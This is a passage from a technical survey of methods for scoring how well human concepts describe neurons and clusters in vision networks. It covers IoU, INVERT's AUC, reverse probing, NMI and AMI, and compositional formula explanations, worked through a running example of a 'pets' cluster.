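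| Mutual information (bits) | yes | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.037 |

The two versions of AUC make opposite errors. When the firing is the ground truth, the broader concept "animal" scores close to "pet". When the label is the ground truth, the narrower concepts "dog" and "cat" score almost the same as "pet", with "dog" slightly ahead (0.873 against 0.865 for "pet").

Mutual information gives "dog" and "animal" equal scores, although their IoUs differ by a factor of three. An image without an animal is almost certainly outside the cluster, and this raises the score for "animal". In general, mutual information drops more when a label covers too little than when it is too broad. If a label exactly matches a unit that fires on 1% of images, removing half the labels at random cuts the mutual information by 56%, while adding enough wrong labels to double the total cuts it by only 25%.

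### INVERT and the pull towards rare concepts

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which labels a unit with the concept that has the highest AUC, treating the human labels as ground truth. It averages a channel's activation map into one number per image, so it needs neither masks nor a firing threshold. AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, so INVERT can attach a p-value to a label. The p-value only partly guards against reading meaning into noise, because Bykov and colleagues use 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories, and about 74 unrelated labels would pass the usual 0.05 level by chance.

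One comparison of INVERT with Network Dissection used the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label is the class itself. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of neurons and Network Dissection for about 19%. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because these neurons have no activation map to lay over a mask. On two segmentation networks, which do produce maps, INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and they tied on the other.

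AUC and IoU often disagree in hidden layers. In the fourth layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the labels with the best AUC averaged 0.90 on AUC but only 0.006 on IoU, while the labels with the best IoU averaged 0.84 on AUC and 0.058 on IoU. In the third layer, the best labels by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. For one neuron in that layer, the best label was "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. "Ocean" had an IoU of zero, yet ocean scenes were among the images that activated the neuron most. Bykov and colleagues see this as a limitation of IoU. The example shows that a thresholded map can miss a pattern that appears in average activations, but a high AUC is also easier to reach with a rare label.

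In their experiments on four ImageNet networks, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single class, which applies to 0.1% of the images. To get broader labels, they set a minimum share of images that a description must apply to. As they raised this minimum to 1% for one neuron, the best description changed from three kinds of large vehicle to public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82. The minimum produces broader labels, but the user has to choose it, and that choice partly determines how broad the labels are.

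Rare concepts also make AUC harder to estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a score computed on a sample of images can stray from its true value. For IoU, the limit depends on the number of images in the union. For AUC with the label as truth, it depends on how common the concept is. Applied to the running example at 95% confidence, their formulas give these margins:

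| Concept | Images with the concept | Margin for IoU | Margin for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 | ±0.12 | ±0.15 |
| Rabbit | 10 | ±0.13 | ±0.43 |

These are worst cases, but an AUC of 0.90 for "rabbit" would be compatible with almost anything. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in 0.1% of images, the errors of AUC and specificity were much larger than those of IoU and coverage. (They use the classification framing, so their "recall" is specificity here.)

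### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the "pets" example into two tests for scores. Both tests start with a unit and its correct concept, then introduce errors into the labels.

- **Missing labels.** They remove each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** They add the concept to random other images until it applies to about twice as many, which makes it too broad.

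A sound score should fall both times. They rescale every score to the range 0 to 1, count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001, and report the share of units for which the score falls. To pass, a score must have a share above 90% in every column of the table below.

In the running example, removing half the dog labels would leave about 40 labelled images, 30 of them in the cluster, the same figures as for "cat". Specificity would stay at 0.75, but IoU would drop from 0.50 to 0.27. Adding 80 random images to "dog" would leave coverage at about 0.60 and cut IoU to 0.30.

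They ran the tests on eight groups of real units and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly, each firing on between 0.01% and 49.9% of inputs. Six of the real groups came from image models and included output neurons, hidden channels and detectors for bird features. The other two came from language models.

Among the 18 scores, accuracy is the share of images on which label and firing agree. Balanced accuracy averages coverage and the true-negative rate, and inverse balanced accuracy swaps the roles of label and firing. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. Mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation with and without the concept. WPMI, which is related to mutual information, measures how much more likely the concept is than usual in each image where the unit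 fires, then adds up the results. "Top-and-random" means that half the sample consists of the most activating inputs.

| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | passes |
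| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 100% | 95.6% | 89.5% | unclear |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 100% | 58.8% | 100% | unclear |
| Specificity | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | fails missing |
| AUC, label as truth (INVERT) | 52.8% | 60% | 100% | 100% | fails missing |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 60% | 99.5% | 100% | fails missing |
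| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 60% | 99.3% | 100% | fails missing |
| Coverage | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fails extra |
| AUC, firing as truth | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% | fails extra |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 100% | 53.7% | 60% | fails extra |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% | fails extra |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 100% | 59.8% | 19.7% | fails both |
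| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 67.2% | 49.2% | 44.1% | fails both |

Most failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal unit, IoU falls by 0.5 and F1 by a third in both tests, however rarely the unit fires. INVERT's AUC falls by 0.17 under missing labels when the unit fires on half the inputs, but by only 0.0025 at 1% and 0.0003 at 0.1%. These failures on rare concepts matter in practice because an ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images. The 60% figures mean that a score detected the damage at three of the five frequencies. On the bird features, each present in at least 5% of the images, INVERT's AUC fell for every unit in both tests.

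Because random damage may seem artificial, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier using real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The five passing scores still registered the change for more than 90% of units, and coverage never fell when a broader category replaced the correct one.

Another test checked whether scores pick out the correct concept for units whose function is clear from their training, such as output neurons. Each score ranked all pairs of units and concepts, and the result is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one. Averaged over ten settings, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. Specificity reached 0.80, although it fails the missing-labels test. INVERT's AUC reached 0.76 and coverage 0.67.

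Coverage's score depends heavily on whether the vocabulary contains both broader and narrower terms for the same things. It was 0.999 with only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which don't overlap. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories and units for them, coverage fell to 0.08, while correlation stayed at 0.94 and IoU at 0.88.

Correlation has the best record overall. Cosine similarity does nearly as well, but it is too sensitive to a constant shift in activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, which doesn't change what the units respond to, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same.

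### What the tests leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a scoring method can pass them and still be poor. A high score also doesn't show that training produced the match. Showing that requires a comparison with an untrained network.

IoU is also less reliable than its averages suggest. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden unit, so the tests treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which favours IoU on hidden units. With labels missing, IoU fell for only 57% of the output neurons of a network trained on Places365, compared with 99% for correlation. The firing threshold is a likely reason. If a unit fires on far fewer images than the concept contains, the union is hardly larger than the concept, so IoU nearly equals specificity and shares its insensitivity to missing labels.

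The tests halve or double a concept, which is a large change, and they don't cover near-synonyms. Suppose the vocabulary also has "canine", which applies to the 80 dogs and to two foxes outside the cluster. Its IoU is 60/122, or 0.492, against 0.500 for "dog". Yan and colleagues guarantee that the candidates their method returns will include the right label, assuming that label beats all others by a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.008, their formula would require more than 115,000 images in the union, which has only 120 in this example. That is too pessimistic for two labels that share 80 images, and they acknowledge that their limits ignore relations between concepts. Still, a ranking that puts "dog" just above "canine" is weak evidence for one word over the other.

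Wrong annotations are a harder problem, because they look just like the damage in the tests. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If a rater with that error rate labelled all 10,000 images in the running example for "dog", about 70 real dogs and 1,290 other images would get the label. For a unit that fired on exactly the 80 dogs, correlation would drop from 1 to 0.19 and IoU from 1 to 0.05, but coverage would still be 0.87. If annotators instead overlooked half the dogs and made no other mistakes, the same unit's IoU would fall to 0.50, while INVERT's AUC would still be 0.998.

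So a score that fails one of the tests can be the safer choice when the labels have the matching fault. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to draw pictures of a proposed label, then compares the unit's activations on them with those on ordinary photographs. Some of the photographs may show the concept but still count as negatives, so labels can be missing. Missing labels barely affect the two scores *CoSy* uses, INVERT's version of AUC and a mean activation difference. In a ResNet18, correct labels for output neurons got an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. AUC therefore separated right labels from unrelated ones, but a score that missing labels barely affect also rates labels that are too narrow highly. To avoid this, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating specificity on generated images, having people judge coverage on real ones, and combining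 the two into F1.

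## Scoring clusters of images against labelled concepts

Coverage, specificity and IoU score one cluster at a time. But k-means divides a whole dataset, and researchers often want a single score for how well that division matches people's labels. The simplest measures require each image to have exactly one label, so that the labels divide the dataset too.

### Agreement with one set of labels

Suppose someone treats the 100 images in the invented cluster as a small dataset and clusters them again. Sixty show dogs, 30 show cats and 5 show rabbits. The other 5 show only a sofa and have the label "no animal".

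**Purity** gives each cluster its most common label and counts the share of images that have the label of their cluster. For N images, clusters U_k and labels C_j,

purity = (1/N)·Σ_k max_j |U_k ∩ C_j|.

If all the images are in one cluster, its label is "dog" and purity is 0.60. (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, use "purity" differently, for whether a learned concept predicts other concepts about as well as its true label would.)

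**Matched accuracy** pairs each label with at most one cluster and each cluster with at most one label, using the pairing that classifies the most images correctly. Images in unpaired clusters count as errors.

**Normalised mutual information (NMI)** starts from the mutual information I between clusters and labels, now summed over all of them. Entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p, measures uncertainty, and I is the entropy of the labels minus the entropy that remains once the cluster is known. NMI usually divides I by the average of the two entropies:

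NMI = I / (½·[H(clusters) + H(labels)]).

**Adjusted mutual information (AMI)** subtracts the amount expected by chance, E[I], from both parts of the fraction:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½·[H(clusters) + H(labels)] − E[I]).

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, derived E[I] by assuming a random shuffle of the images that keeps the size of every cluster and label. For a cluster of size a and a label of size b, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability P(n) that they share n images. E[I] is the sum of (n/N)·log₂(N·n/(a·b))·P(n) over all clusters, labels and values of n.

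The table scores several ways of clustering the 100 images. The rows for random clusters give averages.

| Clustering | Clusters | Purity | Matched accuracy | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs, and everything else | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| One cluster per label | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each label split into groups of five | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
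| Random groups of five | 20 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Random pairs | 50 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Every image alone | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0 |

Splitting a cluster never lowers purity. If a cluster's most common label is "dog", its parts together contain the same dog images, and the most common label in each part covers at least as many images as "dog" does in that part. So purity rises with the number of clusters even when the clusters are random, and it reaches 1 when every image has its own cluster.

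Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of clustering* recommends NMI as the remedy, because the entropy of the clusters increases with their number and lowers the score. This only partly works in the table, where single-image clusters have an NMI of 0.35 even though they give no information about how the network groups images. The problem is worse with many labels. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images fall into 1,000 equal classes, and putting each image in its own cluster would give an NMI of 0.78.

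Vinh and colleagues found the same bias when they compared random clusterings with a fixed "true" one. The average NMI rose with the number of clusters, while the average AMI stayed near zero. In their 2010 follow-up, they stress that correcting for chance matters most when there are few data points per cluster.

In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) also object to NMI's denominator, because it includes the entropy of the clusters being scored. Whether there is one cluster per label or twenty clusters of five images, each image's cluster determines its label, but the NMI is 1.00 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. The paper proposes dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone. It also proposes subtracting the information needed to record how many images each cluster shares with each label,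 which removes the reward for tiny clusters.

How much a score should penalise splitting one concept across several clusters depends on what the score is for. If the twelve dog clusters turned out to be twelve breeds, the low NMI would penalise the network for separating breeds that share one label.

### Results with one set of labels

In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) tested whether current networks group wildlife photographs by species. They used 30 mammal and 30 bird species, with 200 images of each species per run. Their main score is the V-measure, the harmonic mean of I/H(labels) and I/H(clusters), which equals NMI as defined above.

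DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that also learned without labels, had the highest average V-measure over all the clustering methods, at 0.817, against 0.769 for DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and BioCLIP 2, a version of CLIP specialised in biology, averaged between 0.597 and 0.652.

When the clustering method wasn't given the number of species, DINOv3's best score was 0.943. Markoff and colleagues got this score by reducing the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then running HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points. HDBSCAN found an average of 33 clusters for the 30 bird species and 37 for the 30 mammal species, and left out 1.14% of the images. Labelling each cluster with a single species gave the correct species for 94.6% of the clustered images. A hierarchical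 method given the true number of species scored 0.958.

These scores depend on the whole procedure as well as the network. Averaged over all networks and clustering methods, the V-measure was 0.737 with t-SNE but only 0.372 with principal component analysis, a linear way of reducing the vectors to two dimensions. Markoff and colleagues also warn that t-SNE stretches dense groups and distorts the distances between separate ones, so the clusters HDBSCAN finds partly depend on the projection.

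The number of clusters mattered less for DINOv3. Asking for 45 clusters instead of 30 lowered its average from 0.909 to 0.880. When Markoff and colleagues deliberately asked for too many clusters, some of the extra ones separated young animals from adults, males from females, or animals with different coats. Scoring against species labels counts all of these splits as errors.

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, clustered 26 datasets with networks trained only on ImageNet and found a clearer case of clusters that follow something other than the labels. In a collection of photographed house numbers, where the label is the central digit, the clusters corresponded more to the digits' colour and font, so a low adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the labels doesn't mean the clusters are meaningless.

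Lowe and colleagues also found that the better kind of training depended on the images. Networks trained without labels scored 9.8 percentage points lower in AMI than label-trained ones on datasets close to ImageNet, but 4.1 points higher on distant ones such as textures, faces and tissue samples. (Both averages leave out one self-supervised method, MAE, which does poorly at this task without further training.)

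Coarse labels are easier to match than fine ones. On a collection of 10,000 plant and animal species, the clusters explained most of the entropy in kingdom labels but at most 10% in species labels. Markoff and colleagues got much better results for species, but they used newer networks and only 30 species at a time. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports high mutual information between clusters of object categories and broad human groupings in every layer of a self-supervised network. In the label-trained network, mutual information rose with depth, and overall the two networks were comparable.

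### Quantized reverse probing

Scoring against one label per image can't identify a cluster as dogs on sofas, because each image counts as either a dog or a sofa. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) uses every label an image has.

Researchers often test a representation with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts one label from the representation vector. Laina and colleagues do the reverse and predict the vector's cluster from the labels. Their method is "quantized" because it replaces the exact vector with a cluster number.

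1. Run the images through the trained network and divide their vectors into K clusters with k-means.
2. Write each image's labels as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every concept.
3. Train a linear model on 80% of the images, part of which serves for validation. The model takes the whole list and gives a probability for each cluster.
4. On the other 20%, record the probability q that the model gives to each image's actual cluster, and average −log q. This average is the cross-entropy.
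5. Subtract the cross-entropy from the entropy of the clusters.

The aim is to estimate

I(cluster; labels) = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels).

The cluster sizes give the first term. The second is the uncertainty about an image's cluster that remains when all its labels are known. It is hard to compute directly, because with thousands of labels most combinations are too rare to count. But if p is the true probability of a cluster given the labels, then

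H(cluster | labels) = E[−log p] ≤ E[−log q].

Wrong probabilities give a higher cross-entropy on average than the true ones. The model's cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the second term, and subtracting it gives a lower bound on the information, apart from sampling error. The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out images, because a model that had memorised its training images would make the information look too high.

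In the running example, there are 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the cluster of 100 images. The labels "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" together remove 0.064 bits, as much as "pet" would if it were in the label set. A reverse probe can therefore identify a cluster of pets without a "pet" label.

### The red square

Laina and colleagues illustrate the difference from ordinary probes with images of red and blue squares and circles. Suppose a network puts them into four tight clusters at these positions:

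| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue circles |
| Bottom | blue squares | red circles |

A vertical line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape is 100% accurate. No straight line separates red from blue, because each colour occupies two opposite corners. Laina and colleagues give the accuracy of the colour probe in such a case as 50%, which is chance. A line that cut off one corner would get three of the four clusters right, but a standard logistic probe trained on this symmetrical layout does no better than chance. The average accuracy of the two probes makes the representation look mediocre, even though every cluster has an obvious name.

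The reverse probe only has to predict an image's cluster from its labels. For example, it can give a cluster +1 for each attribute that matches the image and −1 for each that doesn't. A red square scores 2 for its own cluster, 0 for the red circles and the blue squares, and −2 for the blue circles. Multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger number brings the probability of the correct cluster closer to 1 and the remaining uncertainty closer to zero. With four equally large clusters, the labels therefore carry the full 2 bits of information about the cluster.

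The network in this example has grouped the red squares without representing "red" in a way a linear probe can find. But the reverse probe can also miss relationships between concepts and clusters. If one cluster held the red squares and the blue circles, and another held everything else, colour and shape together would determine the cluster. A linear model that adds up evidence from the two labels couldn't predict the cluster, so the estimated information would be zero.

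### Results on ImageNet

Laina and colleagues applied the method to networks that were current in 2020 and 2021. They clustered the ImageNet training images into 1,000 groups five times for each network. They combined ImageNet's 1,000 labels with about 1,300 others for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and other properties. The scores below, given as percentages, compare the clusters the reverse probe predicted with the actual ones.

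| Architecture | Training | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1, without labels | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, without labels | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo-v3, without labels | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| Vision transformer | DINO, without labels | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 94.4 | 93.1 |

MoCo trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture among many others. DINO, the first of the series that led to DINOv3, trains a network to give matching outputs for altered copies without comparing them with other pictures. The label-trained networks have an advantage in this comparison because the probe uses the same labels they learned to separate.

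The ranking by NMI is similar to the ranking by ordinary linear probes, but not identical. Among the ResNet-50s, DINO had a linear-probe accuracy of 75.3% and an NMI of 68.7. OBoW, a method that learns to predict which local patterns an image contains, had a lower accuracy of 73.8% but a higher NMI of 71.5.

To find out which labels mattered, Laina and colleagues started with ImageNet's labels alone and added one group at a time.

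| Labels given to the probe | MoCo-v1 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only (NMI) | 47.7 | 67.7 |
| Adding objects | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Adding scenes | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Adding materials | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Adding textures and colours | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Adding other properties | +0.2 | −0.4 |

MoCo-v3's clusters are closer to ImageNet's classes, although it was trained without those labels, and scenes and materials explain little that the classes don't. Extra labels can't reduce the true information, so negative figures such as the drop of 0.4 must come from error in the estimate. With errors that large, gains of 0.2 or 0.3 are too small to interpret.

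Individual clusters show why extra labels help. In MoCo-v2, two clusters both matched the ImageNet label "French horn", and a probe with only ImageNet's labels confused them. When the probe also had the object labels, it could use "person" to tell them apart, because people appeared in only one of the clusters. ImageNet gives each image a single label, so a score based on ImageNet labels alone could not include "person playing the French horn". Laina and colleagues found such pairs by looking for clusters that the probe stopped confusing when it got more labels, then checking which labels' weights differed most. Other pairs separated birds in flight from perched birds and cut fruit from whole fruit.

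### What the total leaves out

The estimated information rises with the number of clusters, K, so networks are comparable only at the same K. Normalising doesn't remove this dependence. When Laina and colleagues clustered photographs of places with MoCo-v2, going from 500 to 1,000 clusters raised NMI from 54.4 to 54.8 but lowered AMI from 51.8 to 47.3. They used 1,000 clusters for their ImageNet comparison and report that using up to 3,000 changed the ranking of only a few methods.

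Most of the added labels came from other neural networks, because labelling ImageNet by hand for so many concepts would be too much work. Laina and colleagues argue that errors in these labels are small compared with the mismatch between concepts and clusters, but they call the sentiment labels somewhat unreliable. Random errors would hide real matches, and errors shared by the labelling network and the network under study could create false ones, for example if both mistook a snowy background for a wolf. Human judges can test clusters without such labels, but that is much slower.

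The learned relation between labels and clusters also carried over poorly to new pictures. Laina and colleagues applied their ImageNet probes to ObjectNet, a harder collection of object photographs. Without ImageNet's own labels, the NMI for MoCo-v2 fell from 60.1 on ImageNet to 26.7 on ObjectNet. Either the clusters or the predicted labels could have changed meaning, and the score doesn't show which.

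The method's main limit for deciding how many concepts an explanation needs is that it gives only one total for all clusters and labels. In the running example, "dog" and "cat" provide 0.060 of the 0.064 bits, but the total could be the same if it took two hundred labels to provide most of the information. The probe's weights give some information about particular clusters, but not a shortest adequate list, because overlapping labels such as "dog" and "animal" can share the weight in many ways.

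### Comparing networks cluster by cluster

Two networks can get the same total for different reasons, so Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, compared the individual clusters of four vision transformers with the same architecture. One learned from ImageNet labels, one was CLIP, and the other two, DINO and MAE, learned without labels. MAE learned by filling in missing parts of images.

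They used a quarter of the ImageNet training images and took vectors for patches, so a cluster could represent fur or a wheel instead of a whole scene. They reduced the vectors with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. Vielhaben and colleagues call the resulting clusters "concepts", although no human label defines them. Each patch i gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, A(i) in a cluster of one network and B(i) in a cluster of another. The distance between the two clusters is the average, over all pairs of patches i and j, of

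| |A(i) − A(j)| − |B(i) − B(j)| |.

If membership is simply yes or no, this is the share of pairs that one cluster separates and the other doesn't.

In the middle layers, DINO and MAE shared clusters for blurriness and zebra stripes, but clusters for a fountain and fog-like patterns had no close counterpart. The early layers of all four networks were more alike than the later ones, and DINO and MAE were more like each other than like CLIP or the label-trained network. The label-trained network's representation changed abruptly between the ninth and tenth layers, where its clusters began to separate into ImageNet's classes. In the eleventh layer of the other three networks, clusters of related things lay close together, and dogs and their relatives formed a distinct region. Related clusters were grouped much less in the label-trained network.

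That seems to conflict with Laina and colleagues' results, where label-trained networks scored highest, but NMI doesn't measure where clusters lie relative to one another. A network can have a perfect dog cluster and a perfect cat cluster and still place the dogs closer to sofas than to cats. Training on class labels rewards keeping classes apart but doesn't require similar classes to be close together.

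The evidence for the missing order is weaker than the pictures suggest. The late layers of the label-trained network were also the ones that UMAP reproduced least faithfully, and repeated runs agreed less there. The comparison can't isolate the effect of labels because it covers only four networks and CLIP was trained on different data. Many patches also fell outside every cluster.

The distance is hard to interpret for small clusters. In the running example, the distance between the cluster and "dog" is 0.012. A set of 80 images that shared none with the cluster would be only 0.035 away, because nearly all pairs of images lie outside both sets. Its IoU with the cluster would be 0, compared with 0.50 for "dog". The distance can rank matches for clusters of similar size, but a low value doesn't establish that two clusters represent the same thing.

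*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also compares parts of networks, but uses latents instead of clusters. Some latents fired only for DINOv2 and seemed to follow depth, perspective and geometric shape. Others fired only for SigLIP and responded both to a thing and to its printed name. These descriptions come from looking at images, and a standard vocabulary of objects could easily lack labels for "corner" or "top face of a box".

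Some recent methods that name clusters one at a time use a fixed vocabulary, and others don't. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) computes the AUC between each cluster and every compatible concept in a labelled bank, then assigns the concept with the highest score. Every cluster gets a single name, even if no concept in the bank fits it well, and several clusters can get the same name.

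*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, labels clusters without a fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model writes one sentence about each of the five samples nearest a cluster's centre, then condenses the sentences into one label. CLIP measures how similar this label is to the images in the cluster. A free-text label could be "pets", but the score uses only images in the cluster, so it has the same weakness as coverage.

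## Describing one unit with a formula of several concepts

The running example's original vocabulary has no word for "pet", but "dog OR cat OR rabbit" applies to exactly the same images. Mu and Andreas turned this idea into a method called compositional explanations, which keeps Network Dissection's threshold, masks and IoU score but describes each unit with a logical formula instead of a single concept.

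### Building a formula

The formulas use OR, AND and NOT. "Water OR river" applies to pixels with either label, "water AND blue" to pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" to water pixels that aren't blue. Each formula defines a set of pixels, so a researcher can score it by IoU like a single concept and then combine it with other concepts.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 Broden concepts that occur in ADE20K to describe the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Adding one concept at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT gives about 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately. That is too many to score one by one, so they used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step.

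1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept and every connective, which gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length, then report the formula with the highest IoU.

With a maximum length of one, this is Network Dissection.

The best single label for Unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts with OR, then excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas summarise this as sports fields in general, except football fields. Someone who knew only the label "bullring" would not expect the unit to fire on a tennis court.

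The fit is still loose, with an IoU of 0.17 (an F1 of 0.29), and most units fit worse. The layer's mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little.

### Why longer formulas score higher

Suppose a formula covers I of the pixels on which a unit fires, and the union of the formula and the firing has V pixels, so the IoU is I/V. Adding a concept with OR newly covers h pixels where the unit fires (hits) and m pixels where it doesn't (misses). The hits were already in the union, because the union includes all of the unit's firing. Only the misses enlarge it:

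new IoU = (I + h) / (V + m).

This is larger than I/V exactly when hV > mI, or

h/m > I/V.

So adding a concept with OR raises the IoU when the ratio of hits to misses in the newly covered area is above the current IoU. We can apply this rule to the running example, using images instead of pixels.

| Formula | New hits | New misses | Hits per miss | IoU before | IoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
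| Dog | 60 | 20 | | | 0.50 |
| … OR cat | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … OR rabbit | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| … OR sofa | 5 | 350 | 0.014 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

"Sofa" would complete the coverage, since the five remaining images all show sofas, but it brings in 350 images from outside the cluster.

The rule is strict here because the IoU is already high. It is much more lenient for real units, whose mean single-concept IoU is 0.059. At that IoU, a new concept improves the score if more than 5.6% (0.059/1.059) of the area it adds consists of hits, so it can be wrong on 94% of that area and still help. It does have to do better than chance, since the unit fires on only 0.5% of all pixels. The running example shows the same effect when the starting label is bad. "Rabbit" alone has an IoU of 0.048, and adding "animal" raises it to 0.157, although 500 of the 590 new images are outside the cluster.

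The required share of hits rises with the IoU, which helps explain why the gains shrink as the formula gets longer. At an IoU of 0.099, the required share is 9%.

Exclusions follow the opposite rule. If AND NOT removes h hits and m misses, the IoU becomes (I − h)/(V − m), which is higher than before when h/m is below the current IoU. For unit 106, at an IoU of 0.16, excluding football fields raises the IoU if the unit fires on less than 14% of the pixels removed. The unit could fire on 10% of football-field pixels, twenty times its overall rate, and the best formula would still exclude them. "Except football fields" therefore means that the unit fires on them too rarely for including them to improve the IoU, though it may still respond to them fairly strongly.

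Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, argue that comparing formulas by IoU favours longer ones by design. On ResNet-18, they found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of units. This is almost inevitable, because the search starts from the best single concepts and looks for improvements. They propose using detection accuracy instead, which is the share of images containing what the formula describes in which the unit fires on some part of it. By this measure, the longer formula scored higher for only 43% of units in ResNet-18, but for 61% in AlexNet. Detection accuracy is a version of specificity that counts images, so it doesn't account for what a label leaves out. But its disagreement with IoU shows that a higher IoU is not enough to establish that the longer formula is the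 better explanation.

Picking the best of billions of formulas also inflates the score by chance more than picking the best of 1,105 concepts does. Some of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 could therefore disappear on new images.

Longer formulas may not help at all under a different score. Bykov and colleagues searched for the same kind of formula with INVERT, which uses AUC, and a single class usually scored best. For rare concepts, the AUC of "A OR B" is close to the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by size, so joining the best concept to a weaker one tends to lower the score. This is why "pet" scored slightly below "dog" on AUC in the running example. Longer formulas helped INVERT only when they required each description to cover a minimum share of images. A minimum of 0.5%, for example, requires at least five ImageNet classes or a broader category.

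### What the formulas say about the units

A ten-concept formula might describe one coherent pattern or several unrelated ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units alongside their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some things people regard as unrelated. Given the sample size, the true share of polysemantic units in the layer could be anywhere from about 23% to 39%.

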